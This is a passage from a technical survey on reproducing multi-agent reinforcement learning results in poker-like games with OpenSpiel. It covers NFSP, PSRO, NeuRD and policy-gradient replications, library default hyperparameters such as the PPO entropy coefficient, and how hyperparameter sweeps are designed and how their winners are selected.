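OpenSpiel's first published NFSP result was poor. Lanctot and colleagues plotted NFSP's exploitability in Leduc alongside that of the policy gradient methods, averaging only the top five combinations of seed and settings for each algorithm. The best single run by any algorithm in the plot reached only about 0.2, whereas Heinrich and Silver had reported 0.06 for NFSP three years earlier. Brown and colleagues report in a footnote that their own NFSP implementation reached 37 thousandths in Leduc, which they describe as substantially lower than the original result. If their unit is a thousandth of the ante, published exploitability for NFSP in Leduc ranges from about 0.04 to 0.2.

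Walton and Lisy started from the ARMAC settings instead. They kept the network and memory sizes and searched the starting exploration rate, the two learning rates and how often the target network is refreshed. The target network is a delayed copy of the Q-network, used to keep the values the Q-network learns from steady. The best configuration used a learning rate of 0.01 for both networks and refreshed the target network every 19,200 game steps.

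With these settings, OpenSpiel's NFSP matched the ARMAC curve very closely. The starting exploration rate of 0.6 in their text is almost certainly a misprint for 0.06, the value Heinrich and Silver used.

A mismatch in the target network's refresh interval is less obvious. The ARMAC experiments made an update every 64 steps, so an interval of 19,200 steps covered 300 updates, the same as in Heinrich and Silver's work. Walton and Lisy's program learns only every 128 steps. If it makes one update each time, the same interval covers only 150 updates, and the target network refreshes twice as often relative to learning. The replication still matched, so NFSP in Leduc seems fairly tolerant of this setting, at least with plain gradient descent.

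### PSRO

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* proposes α-Rank as a meta-solver for PSRO. α-Rank scores policies with a model of evolution, in which stronger policies tend to displace weaker ones, and it also applies to games with more than two players. Walton and Lisy ran PSRO with four meta-solvers:

- a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table
- projected replicator dynamics, an evolutionary rule that keeps every policy in play
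- a uniform mixture
- α-Rank

Walton and Lisy plotted exploitability against the total number of policies in the players' pools, because some meta-solvers can add more than one policy per iteration. The results followed the published curves overall but did not match exactly for each meta-solver. They think it likely that tuning each meta-solver separately would bring the curves closer, and they left that tuning to readers who need to compare meta-solvers.

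Chance is another possible explanation. The program estimates each entry in the payoff table from 1,000 simulated games, so the standard error of an entry is about 3% of the standard deviation of a single game's payoff ($1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$). In Leduc, where several chips can change hands in a single deal, that is very roughly a tenth of a chip. The meta-solver then chooses its mixture from these noisy entries. The appendix lists a single seed for PSRO, and runs with different seeds would show how much the curves vary under the same settings.

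The appendix also lists the oracle, the component that produces each new policy, as "BR". In OpenSpiel this means an exact best response computed from the full game tree. If the plotted runs used this setting, they tested the game-theoretic part of PSRO without the reinforcement learner that normally trains the responses, and the learning rates and network sizes in the same table would have had no effect. The result would then provide little evidence about PSRO in games too large for exact best responses.

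### Policy gradients

Walton and Lisy tested QPG, RPG and RMPG only in Kuhn poker. For each algorithm, they tuned two learning rates, the number of layers (one to five), network width (three values), entropy cost (five), batch size (four) and the number of critic updates per policy update (six). They used Hyperband, which tries only some of the 16,200 configurations in the full grid.

OpenSpiel's version learned somewhat faster than the original early on and ended at a comparable exploitability. Walton and Lisy attribute the mismatched curves mainly to the number of critic updates. If the critic has not caught up with the latest policy, each policy update relies on a noisy signal. They report that convergence depended strongly on this setting for all three methods, and their appendix lists 128 critic updates per policy update for RPG.

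This explanation has some support, because the sweep covered values from 16 to 512. But the search changed several settings at once, and Walton and Lisy show no comparison in which only the number of critic updates varies. They also don't say how many critic updates the original study used. The proposed mechanism, that better value estimates make the policy gradient less noisy, is also untested. The number of critic updates clearly matters, but it may not be the reason the curves differ.

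RMPG's rise in the ranking is also hard to interpret. According to their caption, Walton and Lisy plotted all three replicated methods against only the original RMPG curve, which isn't enough to tell whether RMPG improved or QPG and RPG got worse. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it gives full settings for RPG, only the layers and units for QPG, and nothing for RMPG.

There is also reason not to read much into small differences between QPG and RPG. Srinivasan and colleagues show in the original paper that the two methods' gradients are proportional at any one information state, so much of the difference between the methods should come from step size, which also depends on the learning rate. A sweep that finds a better learning rate for one of them could easily reverse their order.

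### Neural replicator dynamics

The example settings for NeuRD performed poorly in Leduc. Walton and Lisy searched networks of two to four layers and 64 to 256 units, nine step sizes between 0.5 and 4, and thresholds on the action scores from 1 to 3. Their result was far better than OpenSpiel's earlier one. They make conflicting remarks about whether it matched the original result, and it is hard to tell which is right because they give no final exploitability for either curve.

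The threshold deserves a closer look because it is the one setting they single out. NeuRD's updates can push an action's score up or down without limit, which makes training numerically unstable. The threshold blocks updates that would push a score further once it has passed a set bound. If scores stay between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, then with two actions the softmax can never give either one a probability below

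$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\beta}}.$$

This minimum probability is about 1.8% at a threshold of 2 and about 0.25% at 3. A policy with a threshold of 2 must therefore make even a plainly bad move, such as folding a winning pair, at least about one time in fifty. The minimum is approximate because a neural network can overshoot the bound a little. That alone would add some exploitability, which fits with Walton and Lisy's searches, which consistently selected thresholds above the original paper's 2.

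Their appendix, however, lists a threshold of 2, so either the plotted run used the original value or the appendix does not describe that run. A footnote adds that OpenSpiel's threshold works slightly differently from the original and refers readers to issue 148 in the library's issue tracker. The same number may therefore restrict the policy differently in the two programs, and Walton and Lisy may have needed a higher value only to make up for that difference. They did not test this.

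### Seeds and units

Walton and Lisy mention "multiple random seeds" once, for neural exploitability descent in Kuhn, and do not say how many. Their text and captions give no seed counts, standard deviations or confidence intervals for any other result. This does not matter for CFR, XFP and tabular exploitability descent, which are deterministic, but for the neural methods it means readers cannot tell whether a result described as "improves slightly" exceeds the variation between seeds.

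Brown and colleagues ran Deep CFR five times in flop hold'em, and the standard deviation across runs was 2.25 thousandths of a big blind, about 6% of the final exploitability. If Leduc runs vary by a similar proportion, a difference of a few percent between OpenSpiel's results and Steinberger's curve could be noise.

The target results were also calculated differently. Steinberger and the ARMAC team averaged over several runs, while Lockhart and colleagues plotted the best values from their sweep. A replication that reports the best run of a search has an advantage over an average that it doesn't have over another best run. Among the neural algorithms, the Deep CFR replication slightly beat its target, which was an average, while in the larger games the replication of neural exploitability descent failed to match its target, which was a best result. Selecting the best run would produce this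 pattern, though other differences could explain both outcomes.

Units raise a similar problem. Walton and Lisy halve NashConv for their own runs, but Lockhart and colleagues, the ARMAC team and Steinberger do not. Walton and Lisy do not say that they halved the curves they traced.

There is indirect evidence that OpenSpiel handled the factor of two correctly for exploitability descent. The tabular version has no randomness, so a factor of two between the target and the replication would have stood out in Kuhn poker, and OpenSpiel reports a close match. No such check exists for Deep CFR. If OpenSpiel failed to halve Steinberger's curve, its version would actually be nearly twice as exploitable as the target.

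### Which version of the code the results describe

Where the text and appendix disagree, the configuration files in Walton and Lisy's online repository should be more reliable than the printed tables, since their scripts read the settings from there. Readers can check the files for the number of Deep CFR traversals, the NeuRD threshold and the missing RMPG settings.

Their results apply to OpenSpiel release 0.2.0. They report a fix for the exploitability descent bug in their own repository and in OpenSpiel (change 291c5e2). The NeuRD threshold discrepancy was still there when they wrote, and they did not correct it in their experiments. They invited other users to contribute fixes for the failed cases and said they would update the report if the expected results appeared.

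Later studies have not always run the code that Walton and Lisy checked. A close match with release 0.2.0 may not hold for ports such as Rudolph and colleagues' PyTorch version of NFSP, and the example settings may also have changed. Users can run the old version from Walton and Lisy's published software image alongside a current one with the same configuration. If the curves differ over enough seeds to rule out chance, the cause is the code or its dependencies.

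## Library defaults and what they were set for

OpenSpiel's NFSP and NeuRD both did poorly in Leduc poker until Walton and Lisy replaced the settings that came with the code. Such defaults are not necessarily recommendations. Whoever chose them may have had a different game in mind, or may only have wanted a demonstration that finishes in a minute.

### Where defaults sit

Some defaults are in the library's classes and functions, and others are in its example scripts. Anyone who copies a script starts with its values. The code also contains many choices that may never appear in a list of settings, such as the optimiser, the network shape, the treatment of illegal moves and the threshold for clipping large numbers.

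Library code and example scripts can have different default settings. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the best responses inside NFSP and PSRO. Rudolph and colleagues list 128 as the default batch size in OpenSpiel's DQN code, but in the copy of OpenSpiel's example scripts on Hugging Face, the script that trains DQN agents on the board game Breakthrough uses 32. That script also sets the sizes of the network and the replay memory, and leaves the learning rate and exploration schedule to the library code. When a paper reports "DQN with OpenSpiel's default settings", the batch size could therefore be either 128 or 32.

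Example scripts usually serve modest purposes. OpenSpiel's basic CFR example runs 100 iterations of Kuhn poker, and a second example, which calls the faster C++ solver, runs 20. PettingZoo's *CleanRL* tutorial trains PPO on the game Pistonball, and its opening comment describes the code as "exceedingly basic". The file, about 200 lines long, is meant as a reference for users designing their own algorithms.

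Most of OpenSpiel's defaults are meant for Kuhn poker, a game so small that almost any network can store a policy for it and a few hundred games of random play will reach every situation. A run on Kuhn therefore would not show whether the defaults for network size, memory size and exploration are badly wrong for Leduc, let alone for a game with 27 million information states.

### Choices that users rarely see

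Readers have to look in the code to find hidden choices such as the optimiser. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, cites an earlier finding that DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its original optimiser, RMSProp, with the newer Adam.

Another default is whether the two players share a network. In Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, NFSP and PSRO train a separate network for each player, while R-NaD, ESCHER and the generic policy gradient methods train one network for both. A shared network learns from both players' moves, which probably helps when the two players should play similarly. The sweep did not vary this choice, so its effect is unknown.

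Action masking sets the probability of illegal moves to zero before the program picks a move. OpenSpiel's PPO does this, but in Stable Baselines3, a popular general-purpose library, masked PPO is a separate class in an add-on package, SB3 Contrib (*Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*). Users of the ordinary PPO class have to handle illegal moves some other way.

The comments in the masked version also include a warning that value clipping, which limits how far the critic's estimates can move in one update, depends on the scale of the rewards. With a limit of 0.1, the estimates can move by 5% of the reward range in a board game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In Leduc, where a player can win or lose up to 13 chips, they can move by only 0.4% of the range.

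Some defaults change the task. OpenSpiel's PPO example uses a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks a reward by 1% for each step of delay. A win nine steps away counts as 0.91 instead of 1, so the program trains on a slightly different game from the one used to compute exploitability. Walton and Lisy's NFSP settings avoid this by using a factor of 1. Rudolph and colleagues kept PPO's factor at 0.99, reasoning that their games are short. The effect is probably small, but Castro sensibly recommends that papers state the discount factor for both training and evaluation.

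### What the entropy coefficient does

The entropy coefficient shows most clearly how a default can suit one kind of problem and fail on another. Write $\alpha$ for the coefficient, which weights PPO's bonus for randomness. To see what a given value does, take a single decision in which each action $a$ has a fixed value $q(a)$, and look for the policy that maximises expected value plus bonus:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a).$$

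$H$ is the entropy. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The probabilities must sum to one, which calls for a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$q(a) - \alpha\big(\ln \pi(a) + 1\big) - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{q(b)/\alpha}}.$$

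The best policy is a softmax of the action values divided by the coefficient. The odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ are then

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q(a)-q(b)}{\alpha}\right),$$

and they depend only on the gap between the two values and on $\alpha$.

| Entropy coefficient | Odds at a payoff gap of 1 | Odds at a payoff gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $e^{100}$, about $3 \times 10^{43}$ to 1 | $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1 |
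| 0.05 | $e^{20}$, about $5 \times 10^{8}$ to 1 | $e^{2}$, about 7 to 1 |
| 0.2 | $e^{5}$, about 150 to 1 | $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6 to 1 |

At an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the bonus hardly matters unless two actions are almost tied. A value gap of 0.1, a twentieth of the difference between winning and losing, is enough to make the policy nearly deterministic. At 0.2, the same gap makes the policy only somewhat more likely to choose the better action. Clear mistakes are still rare, because a certain win and a certain loss differ by 2, so the odds favor the winning move by $e^{10}$ to 1.

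This matters in games with hidden information, where a policy that shifts quickly to whichever action currently looks slightly better causes the cycling seen in plain self-play.

Matching pennies is a simple example of this effect. With a bonus that pulls play toward even odds, the growth factor is $(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the bonus coefficient. At $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.008 for $\alpha = 0.01$, so play spirals outward, and 0.990 for $\alpha = 0.1$, so play spirals inward. PPO's step size is not directly comparable to $\eta$, so the exact threshold does not carry over, but a bonus that is too weak for the step size will fail to stop the cycling in the same way.

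### Payoff scale and normalisation

The odds formula also shows that a coefficient means little without a payoff scale. Multiplying every payoff by 13 multiplies every gap by 13, so the coefficient must also be 13 times larger to give the same policy. By this reasoning, a value of 0.05 in a game with payoffs of ±1 corresponds to 0.65 in a game with payoffs of ±13.

In Atari video games, the standard test for single-agent methods, researchers usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1, according to Castro. This lets them use the same settings, such as the learning rate, in dozens of games, but it also makes a reward of 1,000 count the same as a reward of 1.

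PPO code often normalises advantages instead, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, in each batch. OpenSpiel's PPO example does this by default, and Rudolph and colleagues kept it on. This in effect maximises $q/\sigma + \alpha H$, which has the same solution as maximising $q + \alpha\sigma H$, so the effective coefficient is $\alpha\sigma$. If every payoff grows by a factor of 13, so does $\sigma$, and the best policy stays the same.

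With normalisation, a coefficient carries over between payoff scales much better, but its practical strength changes during training because $\sigma$ depends on how the players currently play. Two PPO programs with the same coefficient can therefore behave quite differently if only one of them normalises.

### The defaults in seven libraries

Rudolph and colleagues checked the entropy coefficient in the PPO code of seven widely used libraries:

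| Library | Default entropy coefficient |
|---|---|
| Stable Baselines | 0 |
| RLlib | 0 |
| CleanRL | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| OpenSpiel | 0.01 |
| PufferLib | 0.01 |
| RL-Games | 0 or 0.01 |
| Tianshou | 0 or 0.01 |

Two values for one library presumably mean that different scripts use different values.

They averaged exploitability over the PPO, PPG and MMD runs in their sweep for each entropy coefficient. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best averages, and these are 5 to 20 times the highest default in the table. They also fitted a model to predict a run's exploitability from its settings, and the entropy coefficient was highly important for the policy gradient methods.

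The sweep behind these averages multiplied a starting value of 0.05 by powers of two, giving coefficients from 0.00625 to 0.4. It could not test zero, the only listed value for two of the seven libraries, so the case against zero rests on the trend among small positive values. The averages also mix good and bad choices of every other setting. They show that 0.01 is a poor choice on average across those settings, but a careful search of the other settings might still find a configuration that works at 0.01.

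The low defaults make sense for the problems most of these libraries serve. In many single-agent tasks some deterministic policy is optimal, so randomness is useful only for exploration. In *Tuning entropy in PPO*, a post on the RLlib forum, a user finds the default of zero odd but reports that models generally did worse with a higher value. This is one person's experience with a custom environment, but it fits the theory.

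If earlier researchers ran PPO as a baseline with a library's default coefficient, its poor results in hidden-information games may be due more to the default than to PPO. Rudolph and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that fits their data. They did not test it directly by re-running any earlier paper's baseline with only the coefficient changed.

They took their own starting value of 0.05 from Sokota and colleagues' work on MMD, not from a library default, and kept it constant through training instead of following a custom schedule. That work had already used two of the same five games, so the generic methods started the sweep in a good region for the coefficient that matters most. The sweep's range still included OpenSpiel's 0.01, so a low value could still have come out best.

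### How NFSP's settings were passed on

In 2016, Heinrich and Silver ran NFSP with an anticipatory parameter of 0.1, an exploration rate that started at 0.06 and a target network that refreshed every 300 updates. All three settings were still in use in 2025, when Rudolph and colleagues took their starting values from OpenSpiel's Leduc example. The table compares these settings with the values that Walton and Lisy settled on in 2021.

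| NFSP setting | Walton and Lisy, tuned for Leduc | Rudolph and colleagues, starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of recent play | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Memory of past best responses | 2 million | 2 million |
| Examples stored before learning starts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Anticipatory parameter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate, both networks | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Target network refresh | every 19,200 steps | every 19,200 steps |
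| Exploration rate, start and end | 0.06 and 0.001 | 0.06 and 0.001 |
| Steps between learning updates | 128 | 64 |
| Optimiser | plain gradient descent | Adam |
| Hidden layers | four of 128 units | three of 512 units |
| Exploration decay | over 20 million steps | over 10 million steps |

The example's update interval is 64 steps, which matches the ARMAC team's NFSP baseline but not Walton and Lisy's 2021 search. The example's values therefore probably weren't copied from that search. More likely, both sets of values come from the same older settings.

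The optimiser is the difference most likely to matter. Rudolph and colleagues used Adam and the larger network for every algorithm for consistency, but kept the example's learning rate of 0.01, which can produce much larger updates with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient of 0.001 moves a weight by 0.00001. Adam first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the same weight can move by about 0.01, a thousand times as far.

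Adam's usual default learning rate is 0.001. Rudolph and colleagues' sweep for NFSP went down to 0.00125, just above that default, and their sweep for PPO started at 0.00025. The ARMAC team had also used Adam for NFSP, so the combination is not unreasonable, but nobody has shown that a learning rate of 0.01 suits Adam in games thousands of times larger than Leduc.

The Leduc example trains for 20 million games and decays exploration over 20 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, so they shortened the decay to match. The match is rough because a game of Leduc lasts more than one step, so exploration in the original example probably reached its floor partway through training.

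The size of the memory for past best responses has the opposite problem, because it no longer has any effect. At the default anticipatory parameter, only about a tenth of games add moves to this memory, so ten million steps add about a million moves, split between the two players' separate memories. A memory with room for two million therefore never fills, and a larger one would change nothing.

### Defaults assembled from several files

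For PSRO there was no single set of defaults to copy. Rudolph and colleagues put together a starting configuration from several OpenSpiel files:

- the number of simulated games per payoff entry from a PSRO example
- the number of training games per new response from the code that trains the responses
- the learning rate and target network refresh from a file they call the PSRO v2 example
- the batch size from the DQN code
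- the exploration schedule from the Leduc example for NFSP

Each value has a documented source, but there is no sign that anyone had tested the combination.

Some of the default values are poorly matched. Each new response trains for 1,000 games, or very roughly 10,000 steps on a 3×3 board, while exploration decays over 10 million steps. If every new response starts with a fresh Q-learner, as in ordinary PSRO, its exploration rate stays close to 0.06 throughout training. The decay schedule is sensible for NFSP, which trains one Q-learner per player for the whole run.

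The other algorithms' defaults also came from different kinds of problems. Most of R-NaD's are general values from OpenSpiel, and one is from its Leduc settings. OpenSpiel's PPO is adapted from CleanRL's, and its learning rate, clipping range and number of parallel games match PPO's original Atari settings. ESCHER's defaults came mostly from its own paper's settings for phantom tic-tac-toe, which is one of the five test games, and for a larger version of dark hex. ESCHER was still uncompetitive in all five games, so defaults from a similar game don't guarantee competitive performance.

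### When two libraries implement the same algorithm

Two teams using the same hyperparameters may get different results because their libraries make different hidden choices. The best evidence comes from single-agent learning. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent, then tested whether this was safe.

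Hundal and colleagues trained PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game and the same hyperparameters throughout. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, so the algorithm lost most of its performance because of an example script.

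The three better libraries performed about equally overall but differed significantly in nine games. One cause was the maximum episode length. Baselines used an environment package that allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode by default, while the other two used a newer package with a limit of 108,000. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, against 0.88 and 0.95 million for the others. With the 108,000-frame limit, its average fell to 0.85 million, the lowest of the three.

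Matching the limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. Hundal and colleagues also eliminated two other differences between the libraries, in how they clip and average gradients, but the discrepancies remained. Some of the other six may be due to chance, since 56 tests at the 5% level should produce about three false positives. But chance can't explain the gap in Chopper Command, where Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored more than six times as high as Baselines.

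Castro describes a similar hidden option. Some Atari games give the player several lives, and a library can end the episode either when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium end the episode when the game is over, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it at each lost life. In Castro's experiments with DQN, changing this option alone had a large effect on performance.

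Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the code can change a study's conclusions. Islam and colleagues had recommended settings in 2017 for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of those experiments on the same simulated running robot, with Stable Baselines3's DDPG in place of the earlier code:

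| Setting | Conclusion in 2017 | Result with the other code |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | layers of 400 and 300 units are best | two layers of 100 units do as well |
| Reward scale | no scaling is best | no clear difference between the three scales |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Two of the three conclusions changed, but the code may not be the only cause. Hundal and colleagues compared their runs with the published 2017 results and did not re-run the original program. They also trained only five agents per setting, so chance differences between random seeds in either study could explain part of the change. The Atari experiment is stronger evidence because it ran all five libraries side by side on many games.

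None of these experiments involved an opponent. Games with hidden information could be more sensitive to implementation details, because a small change in one player's learning changes what the other player learns from, but no comparison of this size exists for them. In Rudolph and colleagues' study, PPO, PPG and MMD are all based on CleanRL's code, so they should be comparable. They also share any quirks of that code, so their similar results are not three independent confirmations.

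### The case for using defaults anyway

Using default hyperparameters reduces the compute needed to compare algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues' 7,000 runs took over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 hours per run. Running all seven algorithms at their defaults, with ten seeds in each of the five games, would take 350 runs and 5% of the compute. Many researchers have enough compute for the smaller experiment but not the larger one.

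Defaults can also help keep a comparison fair. A team with a new algorithm has an incentive to tune it more than the algorithms it is compared with, which it can't do if they all run at settings that someone else chose. Rudolph and colleagues expected the specialised algorithms to lose, so they took nearly all starting values from outside sources and published a link to the line of code behind each one. Readers can at least check that they did not deliberately choose poor settings for those algorithms.

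The score at the default settings is also the relevant one for the many users who will never run a sweep. An algorithm that does well in dozens of games with one configuration is robust in a way that a score tuned separately for each game does not measure.

The argument that defaults make a comparison honest is weaker when one of the algorithms is new, because a new algorithm has no outside defaults. Its developers choose the settings while they develop it, usually on the same games they report, so its "default" configuration is already tuned. If the other algorithms run at library values meant for Kuhn poker or Atari, the comparison favours the new one even though nobody ran a formal sweep. Defaults are a fairer basis when a third party compares existing algorithms, but they still favour whichever algorithm got its settings from the most similar problem.

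A better source of defaults would be a separate set of games. Castro recommends tuning on one set and comparing algorithms only on another, as early Atari researchers did with five training games. For games with hidden information, a team could tune every algorithm on the tic-tac-toe variants, fix the settings, and report results on Liar's Dice. This would take more compute than using library values but less than tuning in every game. The settings would also come from games of similar size with payoffs on the same scale.

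## Hyperparameter sweeps: range, budget and selection

Researchers tune an algorithm for a game by running a sweep, in which they train it under many configurations and choose among the results. The score they report depends on how they ran the sweep as well as on the algorithm.

### The parts of a sweep

To repeat a sweep, another team needs to know which settings varied and over what range, how many configurations and seeds the first team trained, how long each run lasted, and what rule the first team used to pick the winning configuration. The NFSP sweeps by Walton and Lisy and by Rudolph and colleagues differ on almost all of these points.

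| Part of the sweep | Walton and Lisy, NFSP in Leduc | Rudolph and colleagues, NFSP in five games |
|---|---|---|
| Settings varied | 4 | 13 |
| Range | two or three hand-picked values each | seven values each, from 1/8 to 8 times the default |
| Possible combinations | 36 | up to 97 billion |
| Configurations trained | not stated | 50 |
| Seeds per configuration | not stated | 3 |
| Length of a run | Hyperband stops weak runs early | 10 million steps |
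| Selection rule | not stated | lowest average final exploitability |

The number of environment steps in a sweep is the number of configurations times the number of seeds times the length of a run. Rudolph and colleagues used 50 × 3 × 10 million, or 1.5 billion, steps for each algorithm in each game. The same total would allow 15 configurations with ten seeds each at the same run length, or 500 configurations with three seeds each and runs of only a million steps. More configurations raise the chance that at least one is good, more seeds make it easier to tell which one, and longer runs show how a configuration performs later in training.

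### Grid search, random search and Hyperband

In a grid search, the user lists a few values for each setting and trains every combination, so the number of runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, note that seven settings with three values each take 2,187 runs. Rudolph and colleagues varied eight PPO settings with seven values each, and a full grid would take about 5.8 million runs.

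Random search draws each setting's value at random and stops when the budget runs out. Suppose there are two settings, only the learning rate matters, and the budget is nine runs. A 3×3 grid tries three learning rates, three times each, while nine random draws can try nine different ones. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that for neural networks, random search over the same ranges matched or beat grid search in a small fraction of the computing time.

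Both methods train hopeless configurations to the end. Hyperband, which Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Hyperband*, stops them early. In their worked example, a full run takes 81 units of training, and the first pass goes like this:

1. Draw 81 random configurations and train each for 1 unit.
2. Keep the best 27 and train them to 3 units.
3. Keep the best 9 and train them to 9 units.
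4. Keep the best 3 and train them to 27 units.
5. Train the best one to the full 81 units.

One unit of training budget may be too little to tell good configurations from bad ones, so Hyperband repeats successive halving, each time with fewer configurations and a longer first round. Each pass is called a bracket, and the last one is ordinary random search.

| Bracket | Configurations at the start | First cut after | Full-length runs |
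|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 units | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | no cut | 5 |

The five brackets try 128 configurations and use 1,701 units, equivalent to 21 full runs, even if every round restarts training from scratch. On three image-recognition tasks, Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times faster than random search. On two of the three, repeating the most aggressive bracket beat every other method they tried.

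### Early stopping favours fast starters

Early stopping works when the ranking of configurations after a short run is similar to the final ranking. In a made-up example, configuration A has exploitability $0.6/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ units of training, and configuration B has $4/(t+4)$.

| Units of training | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 27 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
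| 81 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

B finishes about 30% lower, but A leads whenever Hyperband makes a cut. A bracket with room for only one of them keeps A. Only the last bracket, which makes no cuts, is sure to choose B. Li and colleagues therefore advise trying fewer configurations for longer when training converges slowly.

It is an open question how often short runs mislead hyperparameter selection in games. In single-agent tasks such as controlling simulated robots, Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones to fail early, so short runs usually predicted which configurations would do well. Results from individual seeds were much less predictable than averages over seeds.

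Two recent papers take precautions against judging runs too early. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of learning with expert advice, lets every run train for 300,000 of its one million steps before stopping any. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes a multi-agent method with two kinds of critic, tunes on trial runs of 100 episodes per task. It gives methods that learn from a memory of past play 300 episodes, because they need time to fill the memory and reduce their exploration. Even 300 episodes may be too few. The exploration rate falls over 2,000 episodes and is 0.525 at the end of a full run of 1,000. If it starts at 1, it is still about 0.86 at the end of a trial run, so the sweep chose settings for a learner that was acting more randomly than it would at the end of a full run.

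Walton and Lisy ran Hyperband with only two brackets. Li and colleagues aimed for about five in their experiments and never used fewer than three, to avoid too coarse a choice between many short runs and a few long ones. Early stopping might have contributed to Walton and Lisy's failure to reproduce neural exploitability descent in Leduc, where learning was erratic, but they did not compare Hyperband with a search that trained every configuration to the end.

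### The two-stage design of Rudolph and colleagues

Rudolph and colleagues used random search without early stopping. For each setting in each configuration, they drew a whole number $N$ uniformly from −3 to 3 and multiplied the default by $2^N$. NFSP's learning rate of 0.01 could therefore take seven values from 0.00125 to 0.08, each double the last. For settings that must stay between 0 and 1, they raised the default to the power $2^N$ instead, so a default of 0.5 would give values from 0.004 to 0.92.

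They drew 50 configurations per algorithm and trained each with three seeds in each of the five games. With seven algorithms, that makes 5,250 runs. They then took the five configurations with the lowest average final exploitability for each algorithm and game, and trained each again with ten new seeds, which adds 1,750 runs. The main comparison uses the second set of runs, in which the generic policy gradient methods did best.

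Whether 50 draws are enough depends on how many settings have to be right at once. As an illustration, suppose an algorithm works well only if three particular settings each take one of their two best values out of seven. A random configuration meets that condition with probability $(2/7)^3$, or about 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^3\right)^{50} \approx 0.69.$$

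| Settings that must be right | Chance that 50 draws include a suitable configuration | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 36 |
| 3 | 69% | 127 |
| 5 | 9% | about 1,570 |

The calculation assumes that the best values lie inside the range and do not depend on the other settings. Evidence from other areas suggests most algorithms fall in the upper rows. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two settings accounted for most of the effect in each task. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that most algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data were mainly sensitive to one to three settings. Neither study covers games with hidden information, and an algorithm like PSRO, which uses a reinforcement learner inside a game-theoretic procedure, could well need more settings to be right.

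The sampling rule also makes configurations close to the defaults rare, because it changes every setting at once. Each setting has a 3/7 chance of landing on its default or one step to either side. The chance that at least one of 50 draws does so for every setting is about 12% for R-NaD, which has seven settings, about 2% for ESCHER, which has nine, and less than 0.1% for NFSP, which has 13. If an algorithm's defaults are already good, most of the sweep moves it away from them. ESCHER, whose defaults came mostly from one of the five games, is the clearest case. Training each algorithm's unmodified defaults as a 51st configuration would have added only 105 runs to the first stage.

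### Why the winner needs fresh seeds

The best score in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose all 50 configurations are equally good and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best of the 50 will on average look about 2.25 standard deviations better than it really is. With three seeds per configuration, the standard deviation of each average is the seed-to-seed standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{3}$. If exploitability has a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.03, the winner's measured exploitability is therefore about 0.04 too low on average. Re-running the winner on new seeds removes this bias, because luck in the first runs doesn't affect the new ones.

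The error is smaller when configurations really differ. If the true scores have twice the standard deviation of the noise, the winner's score is too high by about one standard deviation of the noise, since most of its lead is real. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of configurations, though, which includes the winner, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

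Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* that the bias from selecting the best configuration rises with the number of configurations and falls with the number of seeds. A larger search therefore overstates an algorithm's performance more than its rivals' smaller searches overstate theirs.

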